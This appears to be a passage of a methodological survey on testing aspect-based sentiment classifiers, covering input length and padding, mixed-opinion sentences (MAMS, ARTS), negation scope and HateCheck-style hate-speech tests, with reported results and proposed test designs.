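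Surrounding text can also make a classifier more accurate. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, asked three language models to find harmful sentences in numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens. Recall fell as the lists grew. But LLaMA-3-8B had flagged too many sentences when it saw them one at a time, labelling 71% of a hate-speech dataset as hateful when only 38% was, and the share it flagged in lists was closer to the true one. Where only 5% or 10% of a list was harmful, its macro-F1 on hate speech and offensive language was slightly higher than for the same sentences one at a time, an improvement that recall alone would not have shown.

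A long input may also require more separate judgements. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave models up to 2,000 short texts at once and asked, for example, how many were positive. They used only texts that every model could classify correctly when given one at a time. With 2,000 texts, each of the 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered fewer than 20% of the tasks correctly.

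In tests of the cheaper and open models, they added irrelevant sentences to each text to find out whether length was responsible. The average length rose from 136 to 326 tokens, but success rates at any given number of texts hardly changed, so the number of texts evidently mattered more than their length. However, a label marked where the irrelevant part began and ended, which may have made it unusually easy to ignore.

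### Padding the same text

Researchers can add irrelevant text to an item while keeping its label, which gives them control over length that a threshold does not. Suppose a researcher wants to know why a classifier scores 92% on short restaurant sentences and 84% on long ones. She can add neutral statements, such as "The restaurant has forty seats", to the short sentences until they match the long ones in length. If accuracy falls only to 90%, the added text accounts for two of the eight points. Most of the remaining gap must come from what long sentences contain, such as additional aspects, contrasts or less common words.

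The comparison works because each sentence keeps its label, aspects and original clues, and the proportion of each label stays the same. On a length split, all of these can change at once. The researcher can also count how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

The result depends heavily on the padding. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted essays between the two parts of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B dropped by 24.2%, even though it could still recite 970 of 1,000 questions word for word. When they inserted 30,000 spaces instead, the effect varied widely among the larger commercial models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 1.0 point and Claude 3.5's by 67.6.

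Du and colleagues also masked the padding, so the model could not use it but it still took up positions. Accuracy fell again, and they concluded that length alone reduces accuracy. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this. In Liu's test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to find a code number in a text. It was right 96% to 99% of the time with 32,000 tokens of visible neutral padding, but only 48% to 54% of the time when the same padding was masked. Masking leaves a long gap in the positions, unlike anything in the model's training, so the masking itself may cause errors.

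When Liu replaced the neutral padding with statements in the same form as the one the model needed, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the loss came from statements that gave a different number for the same code. The models were small and the task was artificial. Liu also found that padding with spaces lowered accuracy on MMLU from 59.1% to 36.0% at 4,096 tokens, while neutral text lowered it to 57.5%. The experiments show that testing one kind of padding is not enough to measure the effect of length, but they don't show that length is harmless.

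Results on other tasks also vary. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), irrelevant text clearly lowered accuracy on the question-answering dataset HotpotQA but only slightly on another, SQuAD. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) placed a long passage of Shakespeare before difficult maths problems, and the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. The model also wrote only about half as much reasoning before answering. Replacing the Shakespeare with mathematical proofs had almost the same effect. Researchers testing a classifier that reasons before it answers should therefore record the length of its reasoning along with the label.

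For restaurant reviews, the natural counterpart to Liu's competing statements is an opinion about something else. The researcher could pad the Thai food sentence once with facts about the building and once, to the same length, with complaints about a neighbouring bakery. If only the complaints change the label for the food, the classifier is picking up opinions about other things. She should also vary where the padding goes. If a classifier reads only the first 512 tokens, padding at the front can push the whole sentence out of its input, and an error is then not evidence of how well it ignores irrelevant text.

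The padding must not change the correct answer. Chen, Wu and Hu discarded any Wikipedia passage that at least one of several guardrails had marked as unsafe. For sentiment, human annotators could label a sample of the padded reviews to check that the original labels still hold. An apparently neutral remark such as "We waited for forty minutes" might make a positive label for the service wrong.

Whatever filler is used, padding leaves all the evidence in one short sentence, so the test can't show whether a classifier can combine clues from different parts of a long review. Testing this requires texts that people wrote at length, with labels that depend on more than one passage.

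## Texts with conflicting opinions

Extra length makes some texts harder to classify and others easier. Conflicting polarity is a more decisive test because it limits the accuracy of any classifier that ignores the aspect. Such a classifier gives one answer for the whole sentence, so it can get at most half of the Thai food sentence right, however well it detects sentiment.

### The aspect-blind ceiling

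When a sentence has more than two aspects, an aspect-blind classifier does best by naming the most common label. If a reviewer praises the soup, the bread and the wine but complains about the waiter, "positive" is right three times out of four. Write n for the number of aspects in a sentence and m for the number that carry its most common label. The highest accuracy an aspect-blind classifier can reach on a set of sentences is

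ceiling = (sum of m over all sentences) / (sum of n over all sentences)

For a test set containing only the Thai food sentence and the one about the waiter, this is (1 + 3) / (2 + 4), or 67%.

Papers rarely report the labels sentence by sentence, but there is a simpler bound. Every sentence with at least two different labels costs an aspect-blind classifier at least one error. If S such sentences supply N instances,

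ceiling ≤ 1 − S / N

With two aspects per sentence the limit is 50%, and with an average of two and a half it is at most 60%.

A classifier that scores above the ceiling for aspect-blind classifiers must be using the aspect, but one that scores below it may either ignore the aspect or use it and fail for another reason, such as missing sarcasm. The ceiling applies only when researchers score every aspect of each sentence. If they scored only one aspect per sentence, an aspect-blind classifier could in principle get them all right.

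### A difference that the full test set hid

Xue and Li built an early test of conflicting opinions in 2018. They merged the SemEval restaurant reviews from 2014 to 2016, which gave them 2,426 test instances, and picked out the sentences whose aspects had different labels. This hard subset has 234 instances: 92 positive, 81 negative and 61 neutral. A sentence with one positive and one neutral aspect qualifies, so the subset is not limited to sentences with both positive and negative opinions.

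Their model, GCAE, computes two sets of features for each short stretch of words, one for sentiment and one for relevance to the aspect. It multiplies the two, so a relevance of zero blocks the sentiment. When the aspect is the food, the model should let "good Thai food" through and block "terrible delivery". For comparison, they trained two networks that aren't given the aspect, a version of GCAE without that input (GCN) and an ordinary convolutional network (CNN). They also trained ATAE-LSTM, an older network that weights words by their relevance to the aspect. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

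| Model | Receives the aspect | Full test set | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | no | 84.28 | 50.43 |
| GCN | no | 84.48 | 50.08 |
| ATAE-LSTM | yes | 83.91 | 66.32 |
| GCAE | yes | 85.92 | 70.75 |

On the full test set, GCN trails GCAE by 1.4 points and beats ATAE-LSTM. On the hard subset, it trails GCAE by 21 points and ATAE-LSTM by 16. On the remaining 2,192 instances, GCN would be right on 88.2% and GCAE on 87.5%. GCAE's overall lead therefore comes entirely from the hard instances, which make up less than a tenth of the data, and the aspect input was slightly unhelpful on the rest.

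The two aspect-blind scores are almost exactly 50%, the highest possible without aspect information on sentences with two aspects that have different labels. If most of the hard sentences are of this kind, the networks must have predicted one of the two correct labels nearly every time. They could evidently detect sentiment but had no way to match it to the right aspect.

A "neutral" instance in this subset can contain both praise and blame, because Xue and Li changed the "conflict" labels of 2014 to "neutral". For the later years, when they had several opinions in a sentence to combine, they subtracted negative from positive labels and called a tie neutral. The result is also much weaker on the 2014 reviews alone, where the hard subset has only 89 instances and keeps "conflict" as a fourth label. GCAE scored 50.55% there and GCN 44.49%, a difference of about five instances.

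Liang, Meng and colleagues (2019) reused these subsets in *A Novel Aspect-Guided Deep Transition Model for Aspect Based Sentiment Analysis*. Their model, which reached 75.73% on the 234 instances, uses the aspect from the first word onwards instead of filtering features at the end. Adding the component that does this raised accuracy on the hard subset from 72.39% to 74.81%, but on the full test set only from 87.54% to 87.72%. The model easily mistook neutral and "conflict" instances for positive or negative ones, which they attribute to the shortage of neutral and "conflict" labels in the training data.

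### MAMS

A subset of 234 instances is small, so other researchers collected a large dataset of only mixed sentences. MAMS (Multi-Aspect Multi-Sentiment) appeared in 2019 and became the data for a competition in 2020. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2020) describe the competition version in *Transformer-based Multi-Aspect Modeling for Multi-Aspect Multi-Sentiment Analysis*. The sentences come from the same collection of New York restaurant reviews as SemEval's 2014 restaurant data. Three researchers labelled each sentence, and the creators deleted every sentence with only one aspect or with the same label for all aspects. The part that uses aspect terms has 11,186 training instances and a test set of 2,676 instances from 1,025 sentences.

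By the bound above, an aspect-blind classifier can score at most 1 − 1,025/2,676, or 61.7%, on this test. Wu and colleagues report 48.45% for an aspect-blind LSTM, an older kind of network that processes one word at a time. With the aspect as input, BERT reached 82.12% and its successor RoBERTa 83.71%. Without the aspect, BERT does only slightly better than the LSTM. *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries* (Xing, Jin and colleagues, 2020) reports 49.25% on MAMS for a BERT classifier that saw only the sentence.

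MAMS differs from a conflict split in more than size, however, because many of its sentences contain no criticism. The test set has 1,085 neutral instances and only 545 negative ones, so at most 545 of its 1,025 sentences can contain a negative aspect. The remaining sentences, at least 480, mix only praise and neutral mentions, as in "We ordered the salmon, and the waiter was lovely." They test whether a classifier can avoid applying an opinion to something the reviewer merely mentions, a useful ability but a different one from telling praise and blame apart.

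The deletion rule also creates a regularity that a model can exploit. Wu and colleagues' model labels all aspects of a sentence together and scored 85.64%, about two points above RoBERTa. They argue that knowing the sentiment of one aspect can help infer that of another. The deletion rule guarantees this in MAMS, because if every other aspect in a sentence is positive, the last one can't be. Some of the two-point gain may come from this rule, which would mislead the model on ordinary reviews, where aspects usually agree.

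### ARTS

Xing and colleagues edited existing sentences instead of collecting new ones. They started from the 2014 test sets, in which about 80% of restaurant instances and 84% of laptop instances come from sentences in which every aspect has the same label. They first tested models on unedited instances whose label differed from that of every other aspect in the sentence. Their best model scored 63.93% on the 122 such restaurant instances, compared with 86.70% on the whole restaurant test set, and 59.32% on the 59 such laptop instances, compared with 78.53% on the whole laptop test set.

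To get more cases, they wrote a program that makes up to three variants of each instance. The table shows the variants of "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" when the burgers are the target (the aspect to classify).

| Edit | New sentence | Label for the burgers |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the target opinion | Terrible burgers, but crispy fries. | negative |
| Reverse the other opinions | Tasty burgers, but soggy fries. | positive |
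| Add opposed aspects | Tasty burgers, crispy fries, but poorest service ever! | positive |

To reverse an opinion, the program looks up an antonym with the same part of speech or, if it finds none, inserts "not". It also changes "and" to "but" where needed. For the second edit, if another aspect already has the opposite sentiment, the program exaggerates that sentiment with a word such as "extremely". For the third, it appends one to three opinions from elsewhere in the dataset. The resulting Aspect Robustness Test Set (ARTS) has 3,530 restaurant instances, up from 1,120, and 1,877 laptop instances, up from 638.

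Two native speakers judged about 92% of the sentences fluent and 94% to 95% to have the intended sentiment. Annotators repaired the rest with small changes. The most common fault was a wrong antonym, as when "light", describing a laptop's weight, became "dark". The program couldn't reverse some opinions, such as the complaint implied by "a 2-hour wait".

Xing and colleagues also introduced a strict score, which counts an instance as correct only if the classifier labels the original and all its variants correctly. The table gives restaurant results for four of their nine models, in percent, before and after editing. BERT-PT is a version of BERT with extra training on reviews. The figures before editing differ because the program could not apply every edit to every instance.

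| Model | Target reversed | Others reversed | Opposed aspects added | All versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect-blind BERT | 89.60 → 44.80 | 89.86 → 57.21 | 80.62 → 30.89 | 80.62 → 10.89 |
| GCAE | 85.11 → 23.17 | 88.06 → 72.97 | 76.96 → 54.91 | 76.96 → 13.12 |
| BERT | 90.07 → 63.00 | 91.44 → 83.33 | 83.04 → 79.20 | 83.04 → 54.82 |
| BERT-PT | 92.20 → 72.81 | 92.57 → 81.76 | 86.70 → 80.27 | 86.70 → 59.29 |

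Reading the last column as ordinary accuracy exaggerates the damage. A classifier that is right on 85% of each of four versions, with independent errors, gets all four right only 52% of the time. The columns for single edits are more informative. Adding opposed aspects lowers BERT's accuracy by only four points but lowers aspect-blind BERT's by 50, as one would expect if BERT largely bases its predictions on the target aspect.

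Reversing the target opinion hurts performance much more, and confusion between aspects can't be the whole reason. GCAE receives the aspect, yet it does far worse on this edit than aspect-blind BERT. Most of the original labels are positive, so most of the reversed ones are negative, and a network that tends to predict "positive" will do badly. It may also not have learned some of the antonyms.

### Training on mixed sentences

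Xing and colleagues then changed the training data and tested again on the edited restaurant reviews. They trained one set of models on MAMS instead of the SemEval reviews, and another on the SemEval reviews plus training sentences edited by the same program. The table gives the strict score in percent. TD-LSTM is an older network that processes the text on each side of the aspect separately.

| Model | SemEval only | MAMS | SemEval plus edited sentences |
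|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect-blind BERT | 10.89 | 12.95 | 45.80 |
| TD-LSTM | 30.18 | 41.60 | 62.76 |
| BERT | 54.82 | 62.77 | 74.82 |
| BERT-PT | 59.29 | 62.77 | 74.64 |

Training on MAMS improved the aspect-aware models by 3 to 11 points and barely improved the aspect-blind one. That fits the idea that models learn to use the aspect from mixed sentences, although MAMS also has about three times as many training instances as the SemEval restaurant data.

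Training on edited sentences raises scores even more, and Xing and colleagues recommend it because it works for any dataset. The higher scores are weak evidence, though, that aspect-aware models separate aspects better. Aspect-blind BERT, which isn't given the aspect and so can't have learned to use it, gained 35 points from this training, more than BERT or BERT-PT. On laptops it rose from 17.40% to 53.92%, slightly above the 53.29% that BERT-PT had reached without such training. The editing program probably leaves patterns that a classifier can learn. It always adds opinions at the end of the sentence and never about the target, so a classifier can learn to ignore the end. Words like "extremely" also often mark the opinions to disregard. The aspect-aware models could have learned the same patterns.

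### How realistic is a test of mixed sentences?

Conflicting opinions are less common in most reviews than in MAMS. *Survey of Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis Datasets* (2022) observes that most SemEval sentences have one aspect or several with the same sentiment, which reduces the task to classifying whole sentences. In the pooled SemEval test data, 6.6% of the instances come from sentences with conflicting polarity. If a classifier that ignores aspects gets half of those wrong, it loses about three percentage points of overall accuracy, which some developers could accept for a simpler system.

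Those three points may matter more than their size suggests. A restaurant owner who wants to know what to fix would learn little from a system that labels "great food, terrible delivery" as praise. The sentences in MAMS are real, but they make up a larger share of the dataset than they would of ordinary reviews. A test made only of them measures whether a classifier can separate opinions, but not how often it will be right in use.

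The main weakness of testing only on mixed sentences is that it can miss the opposite error, where a classifier finds disagreement everywhere. Such a classifier might rate the fries negatively because the burgers are tasty. It would often be right on mixed sentences, so the error would show up only on sentences whose aspects agree. Researchers therefore need scores on both kinds of sentence. The score on sentences whose aspects agree is particularly important for a model trained on MAMS, because its training data contains no such sentences.

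### Why the 2026 conflict split looks easy

Given these results, the 95.40% accuracy that Xia and colleagues report on their conflict split is surprisingly high. Their model scored about 83% on the long split. They did not test an aspect-blind classifier, but one could reach 95.4% only if the sentences averaged more than 20 aspects each, so their model must be using the aspect. Its much higher accuracy on these sentences than on long ones still needs explaining.

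One possible explanation for the gap is that neutral instances make up only 3% of the conflict split, compared with 15% of the long one. If the model got 60% of neutral instances right in both, it would need to get 96.5% of the positive and negative instances right to reach 95.4% on the conflict split. The same rates would give about 91% on the long split, so the different label mix would explain four or five of the 12 to 13 points. It can't explain them all, because even a model that missed every neutral instance would reach 83.3% on the long split by this calculation, slightly above the actual score. Xia and colleagues' model did better than that on neutral instances, since its macro-F1 on the long split was about 78%, and a model with an F1 of zero for one of three labels can't exceed 67%.

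Training on similar sentences probably helped as well, especially if Xia and colleagues trained only on the filtered data. But such training isn't enough by itself. A tenth of Xue and Li's training data came from hard sentences, and GCAE still reached only 70.75%. RoBERTa, trained on thousands of mixed sentences from MAMS, reached 83.71% on a test where 41% of the labels are neutral.

Duplicates between the training and test data matter less. About a fifth of the pooled test instances come from the 2015 test reviews, which are also in the training pool. If the same is true of the conflict split and the model got all of those instances right, it would still need 94% accuracy on the rest to match its overall score on that split.

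The selection rule may account for much of what remains. A sentence enters the conflict split only if annotators found both praise and blame in it, and opinions that annotators label with confidence tend to be explicit. Long sentences need not contain explicit opinions. Xia and colleagues discuss three of their model's high-confidence errors, two of which involve sentiment that the reviewer implied without using an opinion word. Annotators could test this conjecture by marking which opinions in each split are explicit.

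The high accuracy also makes it hard to compare versions of the model. When Xia and colleagues reversed the order in which the model combines DeBERTa's layers, accuracy on the conflict split rose to 95.79%. That is two more correct answers over three runs, so the result does not support the idea that layer order matters for mixed sentences.

### Large language models

Recent studies of large language models mostly report scores on whole test sets, which are little help in judging how models handle mixed sentences. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (Liskowski and Jankowski, 2026) reports 87.19% for GPT-4o, 87.90% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89.87% for the largest Llama 3.1 on the 2014 restaurant reviews. Xia and colleagues gave smaller or older models five examples each and got 82.75% for Qwen3-8B and 78.85% for GPT-3.5 on the same reviews. BERT had already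 reached 80.62% without being given the aspect, so the scores of Qwen3-8B and GPT-3.5 don't show whether those models use it.

Liskowski and Jankowski also tested models on a combination of 17 public datasets and synthetic texts, with "mixed" as one of five labels. GPT-4o scored 82.15% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 83.65%, while an 8-billion-parameter model they trained on this data reached 93.03%. The "mixed" label describes a single aspect, much like SemEval's "conflict" label. They also used it where two copies of a text had contradictory labels for the same aspect. They don't report accuracy on "mixed" separately. Part of the trained model's lead probably comes from learning these datasets' labelling habits. They note that annotators often confuse weak emotions with neutral ones.

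Zheng, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis*, tested four open models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters on SemEval reviews that had at least two aspects and two changes of sentiment. The models had to name the overall sentiment of each review. SemEval has no labels for this, so Zheng and colleagues used a weighted vote of the models' own answers as the correct one. The larger models scored above 95%, which measures their agreement with that vote.

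For a harder test, they wrote 100 short narratives in which the emotion changes at least twice, for example from fear to happiness. The accuracy of Gemma2-9b, a mid-sized model, fell from 92% on texts with two changes to 78% on those with three. It also fell from 81% to 73% as the number of different emotions rose from three to four. These groups are small, and texts with more changes are probably longer. Asking the models to work through the sentiment of each aspect before answering helped the smallest model, in one case raising its accuracy from 24% to 62%, but made little difference to the larger ones.

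Newer open models need few examples to do well on restaurant reviews. In *Prompting Is All You Need*, Hellwig, Donhauser and colleagues (2026) had the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 find the aspects in each review and their sentiment. With 100 examples in the prompt, it beat older models trained on the full SemEval data for 2015 and 2016. Across five datasets, it scored roughly two to seven F1 points below a version of Gemma 4 trained on about a thousand examples. An output counts as correct only if every part matches the annotation, so a slightly different aspect term lowers the score as much as a wrong sentiment.

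None of these four studies gives a language model's score on MAMS, ARTS or a SemEval conflict split. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable. Those newer models probably find sentences with one clear compliment and one clear complaint easy, and most of their remaining errors would probably involve neutral labels, on which people also disagree. MAMS would be an easy way to check, since a model would have to use the aspect to score above 61.7% on the competition version. But its sentences and labels have been public for years and may be in the models' training data, so a researcher would also want newly written mixed reviews.

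## Texts with negation

In texts with negation, a classifier has to detect whether another word changes what an opinion word means. For example, "The soup was good" and "The soup was not good" contain the same opinion word but need opposite labels. This differs from texts with conflicting opinions, where the classifier has to match each opinion word to the right aspect.

### Cue and scope

A negation cue such as "not" is easy to find, but its scope, the part of the sentence whose meaning the cue reverses, is harder to determine. All four of these invented reviews contain "good" and "not".

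| Review | What "not" applies to | Effect on the opinion of the soup | Label for the soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was not good. | "good" | reverses it | negative |
| The soup was good, but the waiter did not smile. | "smile" | none, since it concerns the service | positive |
| The soup was good but not outstanding. | "outstanding" | softens it | positive, perhaps neutral |
| The soup was not only good but cheap. | "only" | none | positive |

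If the third review counts as positive, a classifier that ignores "not" and relies on "good" gets three of the four right, while one that reverses the sentiment whenever it finds "not" gets only the first right. The classifier that ignores negation would therefore score higher on a test set of such reviews. Barnes and colleagues' results suggest that real data can have the same problem.

### What a word list finds

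*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav et al., 2025) sorts negation into types for testing search engines. The table applies its main types to the soup example.

| Type | Typical signals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sentential | no, not, none | The soup was not hot. |
| Exclusionary | besides, others | Everything besides the soup was good. |
| Affixal | un-, in-, -less | The soup was flavourless. |
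| Implicit | lack, fail, refuse | The soup lacked salt. |
| Contrasting | pairs of opposites | The soup was cold. |

Xia and colleagues give five example cues for their negation split, and a search for those cues would find only the first of these sentences. Contrasting negation can't be found in a single sentence with any word list, because "cold" negates something only in comparison with "hot".

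Leaving out some of these types can be reasonable. A classifier can learn "flavourless" as a negative word without combining it with other words, just as the one-word classifier learned "terrible". A researcher who wants to test whether a classifier combines words may therefore prefer separate cues such as "not", but the result then applies only to negation with separate cues.

A longer list of cues helps, but affixal negation needs a very long one. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) uses a list of 214 cues to collect sentences from Wikipedia. The list contains 167 affixal cues, 36 other single words and 11 phrases. The three most frequent cues of each type account for 65% of the single-word examples but only 24% of the affixal ones.

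Tan and Blanco match whole words, and they look for the longest cue first so that "no longer" doesn't count as "no". Searching for prefixes would produce false matches, since a search for the "a-" in "atypical" would also find "attention". Matching the longest cue first would also let a researcher recognise "not only" and "no doubt" as phrases and exclude them. It would not help with "I can't wait to go back", where only the meaning shows that the reviewer is pleased.

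Tan and Blanco also trained BERT-large to predict whether the next sentence in a text contains negation, then tested it on questions about passages with negation. Training on examples with affixal cues raised accuracy from 46.8% to 50.1%, while training on single-word cues raised it to 48.3%. Affixal examples helped more even on questions about single-word cues. The greater variety of affixal cues may explain this better than anything special about affixes. Before the extra training, BERT-large did about equally well on affixal and single-word negation (47.0% and 46.9%), so there is little reason to assume that a filter limited to words like "not" misses only easy cases.

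### Negation mixed with length and label

The negation split contains only long sentences, so its score is best compared with the score on the long split. Xia and colleagues' model was about one point more accurate on the negation split, so the scores are no evidence that negation made long sentences harder to classify.

The split's high share of negative labels also makes the results harder to interpret. A classifier that answers "negative" whenever a sentence contains a cue would be right on 52% of the split. The model clearly does better than that, but if it leans towards "negative" when a difficult sentence contains "not", its answer will usually be counted as correct, whatever the scope of the negation.

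Xia and colleagues' analysis of how the model weights its layers has the same problem. They compared test samples with and without negation. On samples with negation, the model put 3.12 percentage points more weight on its deepest layers and 2.79 points less on the shallowest of the layers it uses. They call this direct evidence that negation makes the model rely on deeper layers. However, sentences with negation are probably longer and more often negative in sentiment, and either difference could cause the shift.

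### A two-by-two design

To separate the effects, a researcher can sort test instances by both length and negation. She then gives all four groups the same proportions of positive, negative and neutral labels, so that "negation means negative" no longer earns extra points. Suppose a classifier has these accuracies:

| | No cue | Cue | Loss with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences | 94% | 86% | 8 points |
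| Long sentences | 88% | 74% | 14 points |

Length alone lowers the score by 6 points and negation alone by 8, but long sentences with a negation cue score 20 points lower than short sentences without one. The remaining 6 points are lost only when length and negation occur together, perhaps because the cue is further from the opinion word. Comparing only short sentences without a cue and long sentences with one could therefore lead readers to attribute the whole loss to negation.

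Within each row, sentences with a negation cue also need to be about as long as those without one. The "cue" column should include only instances where the cue applies to the opinion about the aspect in question. Instances with a cue elsewhere in the sentence can form a third column, which would show whether the classifier reacts to "not" regardless of its scope. Annotators would have to mark the scope, since a word list can only find the cues.

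The SemEval data are too small for this. The negation split has only eight neutral instances, so equal numbers of all three labels would leave 24 instances for the group of long sentences with a cue. Dropping the neutral label would leave 58 but would no longer test the classifier on neutral instances. Either way, the researcher would need to collect more reviews.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, used a similar grid to test 29 language models on logic. The models read a statement such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party" and judged whether a conclusion followed from it. Some questions began "Is it true that" and others used a negated form, such as "Is it false that". The accuracy of one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, shows why all four groups matter:

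| | Affirmative question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 99.7% (correct answer: yes) | 16.0% (correct answer: no) |
| Conclusion does not follow | 3.0% (correct answer: no) | 87.8% (correct answer: yes) |

The model answers "yes" nearly all the time, so negation appears to ruin its reasoning in the top row and greatly improve it in the bottom row. To expose this kind of bias, Hasan and colleagues averaged accuracy separately over the two "yes" groups and the two "no" groups, then took the lower figure. Only nine of the 29 models exceeded 50% on this measure. The researchers had turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the models might do better in normal use.

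Accuracy also depended on how the negation was worded. It averaged 52.3% for questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" but 33.6% for those with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. But people often ask "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, and Sonnet answered "yes" to 84.5% of the questions with "not". It may have answered them in that ordinary sense, which the scoring counted as wrong. Reviews can contain the same construction, as in "Wasn't the soup wonderful?", which is praise despite the negation cue.

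### Sensitive to negation but often wrong

A wrong answer on a negated text doesn't show that the negation had no effect. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 648 pairs of prompts to six open base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. A pair might begin "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The researchers checked whether each model gave a higher probability to the correct next word than to the word that fits the other prompt. For the negated prompt here, the correct word could be "mammal" and the other word "frog".

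The models were right on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet in 95% to 98% of pairs, adding the negation shifted the probabilities towards the right word. For example, a model might give "frog" 20 times the probability of "mammal" without "not" and twice the probability with it, so its answer to the negated prompt would still be wrong.

Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to the models' later layers, where some components promote words associated with "amphibian" with or without "not" before it. When they stopped the later layers from using most of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. They chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts, so these figures are probably slightly too high. The improvement still suggests that the models had processed the negation correctly before a surface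 association overrode it.

Researchers could look for the same pattern in a sentiment classifier by comparing its probabilities for "The soup was good" and "The soup was not good". If the probability of "positive" drops from 99% to 60%, the classifier has responded to the negation even though its label is still wrong, whereas a probability that stays at 99% means it has effectively ignored the negation. Both cases count as errors when measuring accuracy on a negation split, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

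Newer commercial models also make mistakes with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any answer except Madrid would do for the second. When the models had answered the first question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer to the second in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. In the rest, they repeated their first answer, which was now wrong. Open models repeated their answers more often when they had been more confident in them.

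These figures are of little use for estimating the error rate on reviews. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might treat the question as a mistake. "The soup was not good" is an ordinary sentence with an obvious purpose, and a sentiment classifier only has to choose from a short list of labels.

The experiment also shows that negation cues aren't interchangeable. Yoon and colleagues made versions of each question with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", and used GPT-5.6 Luna to remove unsuitable ones. The model rejected 17% of the versions, mostly because the negation no longer applied to the whole original question. "Never" was the cue in 84% of those cases, largely because it adds a claim about time. Similarly, in a review, "The soup is never hot" refers to many visits, while "The soup is not hot" may refer to only one.

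### Training on negation

Training on negation can make a model better at classifying sentiment, though not necessarily because it handles negation better. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), Truong, Verspoor and colleagues trained MPNet, an encoder that turns each text into a list of numbers that a simple classifier can use. Ideally, texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They had GPT-3.5 write negated and softened versions of about 31,000 sentences, then trained MPNet to give each softened version ("I will probably go") a list similar to the original's and each negated version ("I will not go") a very different one.

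The average score on a standard set of classification tasks rose from 65.07 to 69.74, and Truong and colleagues report a large increase on the sentiment datasets among them. They suggest this is because people often soften their opinions and use negation to express negative ones. But some of the negated versions replaced a word with its opposite, such as "flying" with "grounded". Learning to separate opposites would help a model distinguish "delicious" from "disgusting" even in reviews without a negation cue. Comparing the improvement on reviews with and without cues would help decide between the explanations.

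The encoder did not learn to treat every negation cue as a reversal. In one example, training lowered the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39, but raised its similarity to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" from 0.78 to 0.85. However, the average score for finding relevant documents fell from 43.10 to 35.75 after training.

### Negated hate speech

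Mistakes with negation can do more harm in content moderation, where a system may delete a post that defends the people it is supposed to protect. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 29 sets of short test cases for hate-speech classifiers and ran them on two BERT classifiers and two commercial systems, Perspective and SiftNinja. In one set, negation makes a positive statement hateful, and in another it makes a hateful statement harmless. The table gives accuracy in percent, with X standing for a protected group.

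| Example | Correct label | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "X lives do not matter." | hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| "No X deserves to die." | not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Average of the two | | 48.9 | 36.4 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| "I live with two X." | not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |

A classifier that always answers "hateful" would average 50% on the two negation tests, and none of the four classifiers tested did noticeably better. Taken alone, Perspective's 96.4% on the first test would wrongly suggest that it handles negation very well.

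The neutral statements in the last row help to explain the errors. The first BERT classifier usually labels any mention of a protected group as hateful, so its failure on "No X deserves to die" is weak evidence that it mishandles negation. Perspective gets most neutral mentions right, which makes it more likely that words such as "die" trigger the wrong label. SiftNinja caught only 4.5% of direct threats, so its score of 96.2% on the harmless statements mostly reflects how rarely it flags anything.

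Researchers have since extended these tests to other languages. Multilingual HateCheck has 36,582 cases in ten languages, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) keeps both negation tests for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Native speakers checked the translated cases and marked any that sounded unnatural. This check is important because a literal translation can change the scope of a negation.

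Language models handle negation better than the classifiers of 2020. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama-3 misclassified 37% of the harmless negated statements in HateCheck and Flan-T5 22%, compared with about 87% for the two BERT classifiers. But Llama-3 misclassified 94% of the posts that quote hate speech in order to condemn it. Like the negated statements, these posts contain hateful words that the writer rejects.

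### Checking the remainder

When a study gives accuracy for a whole test set and for the part with negation, readers can calculate the accuracy on everything else. If w is the share of items with a cue,

accuracy on the rest = (overall accuracy − w × accuracy with a cue) / (1 − w)

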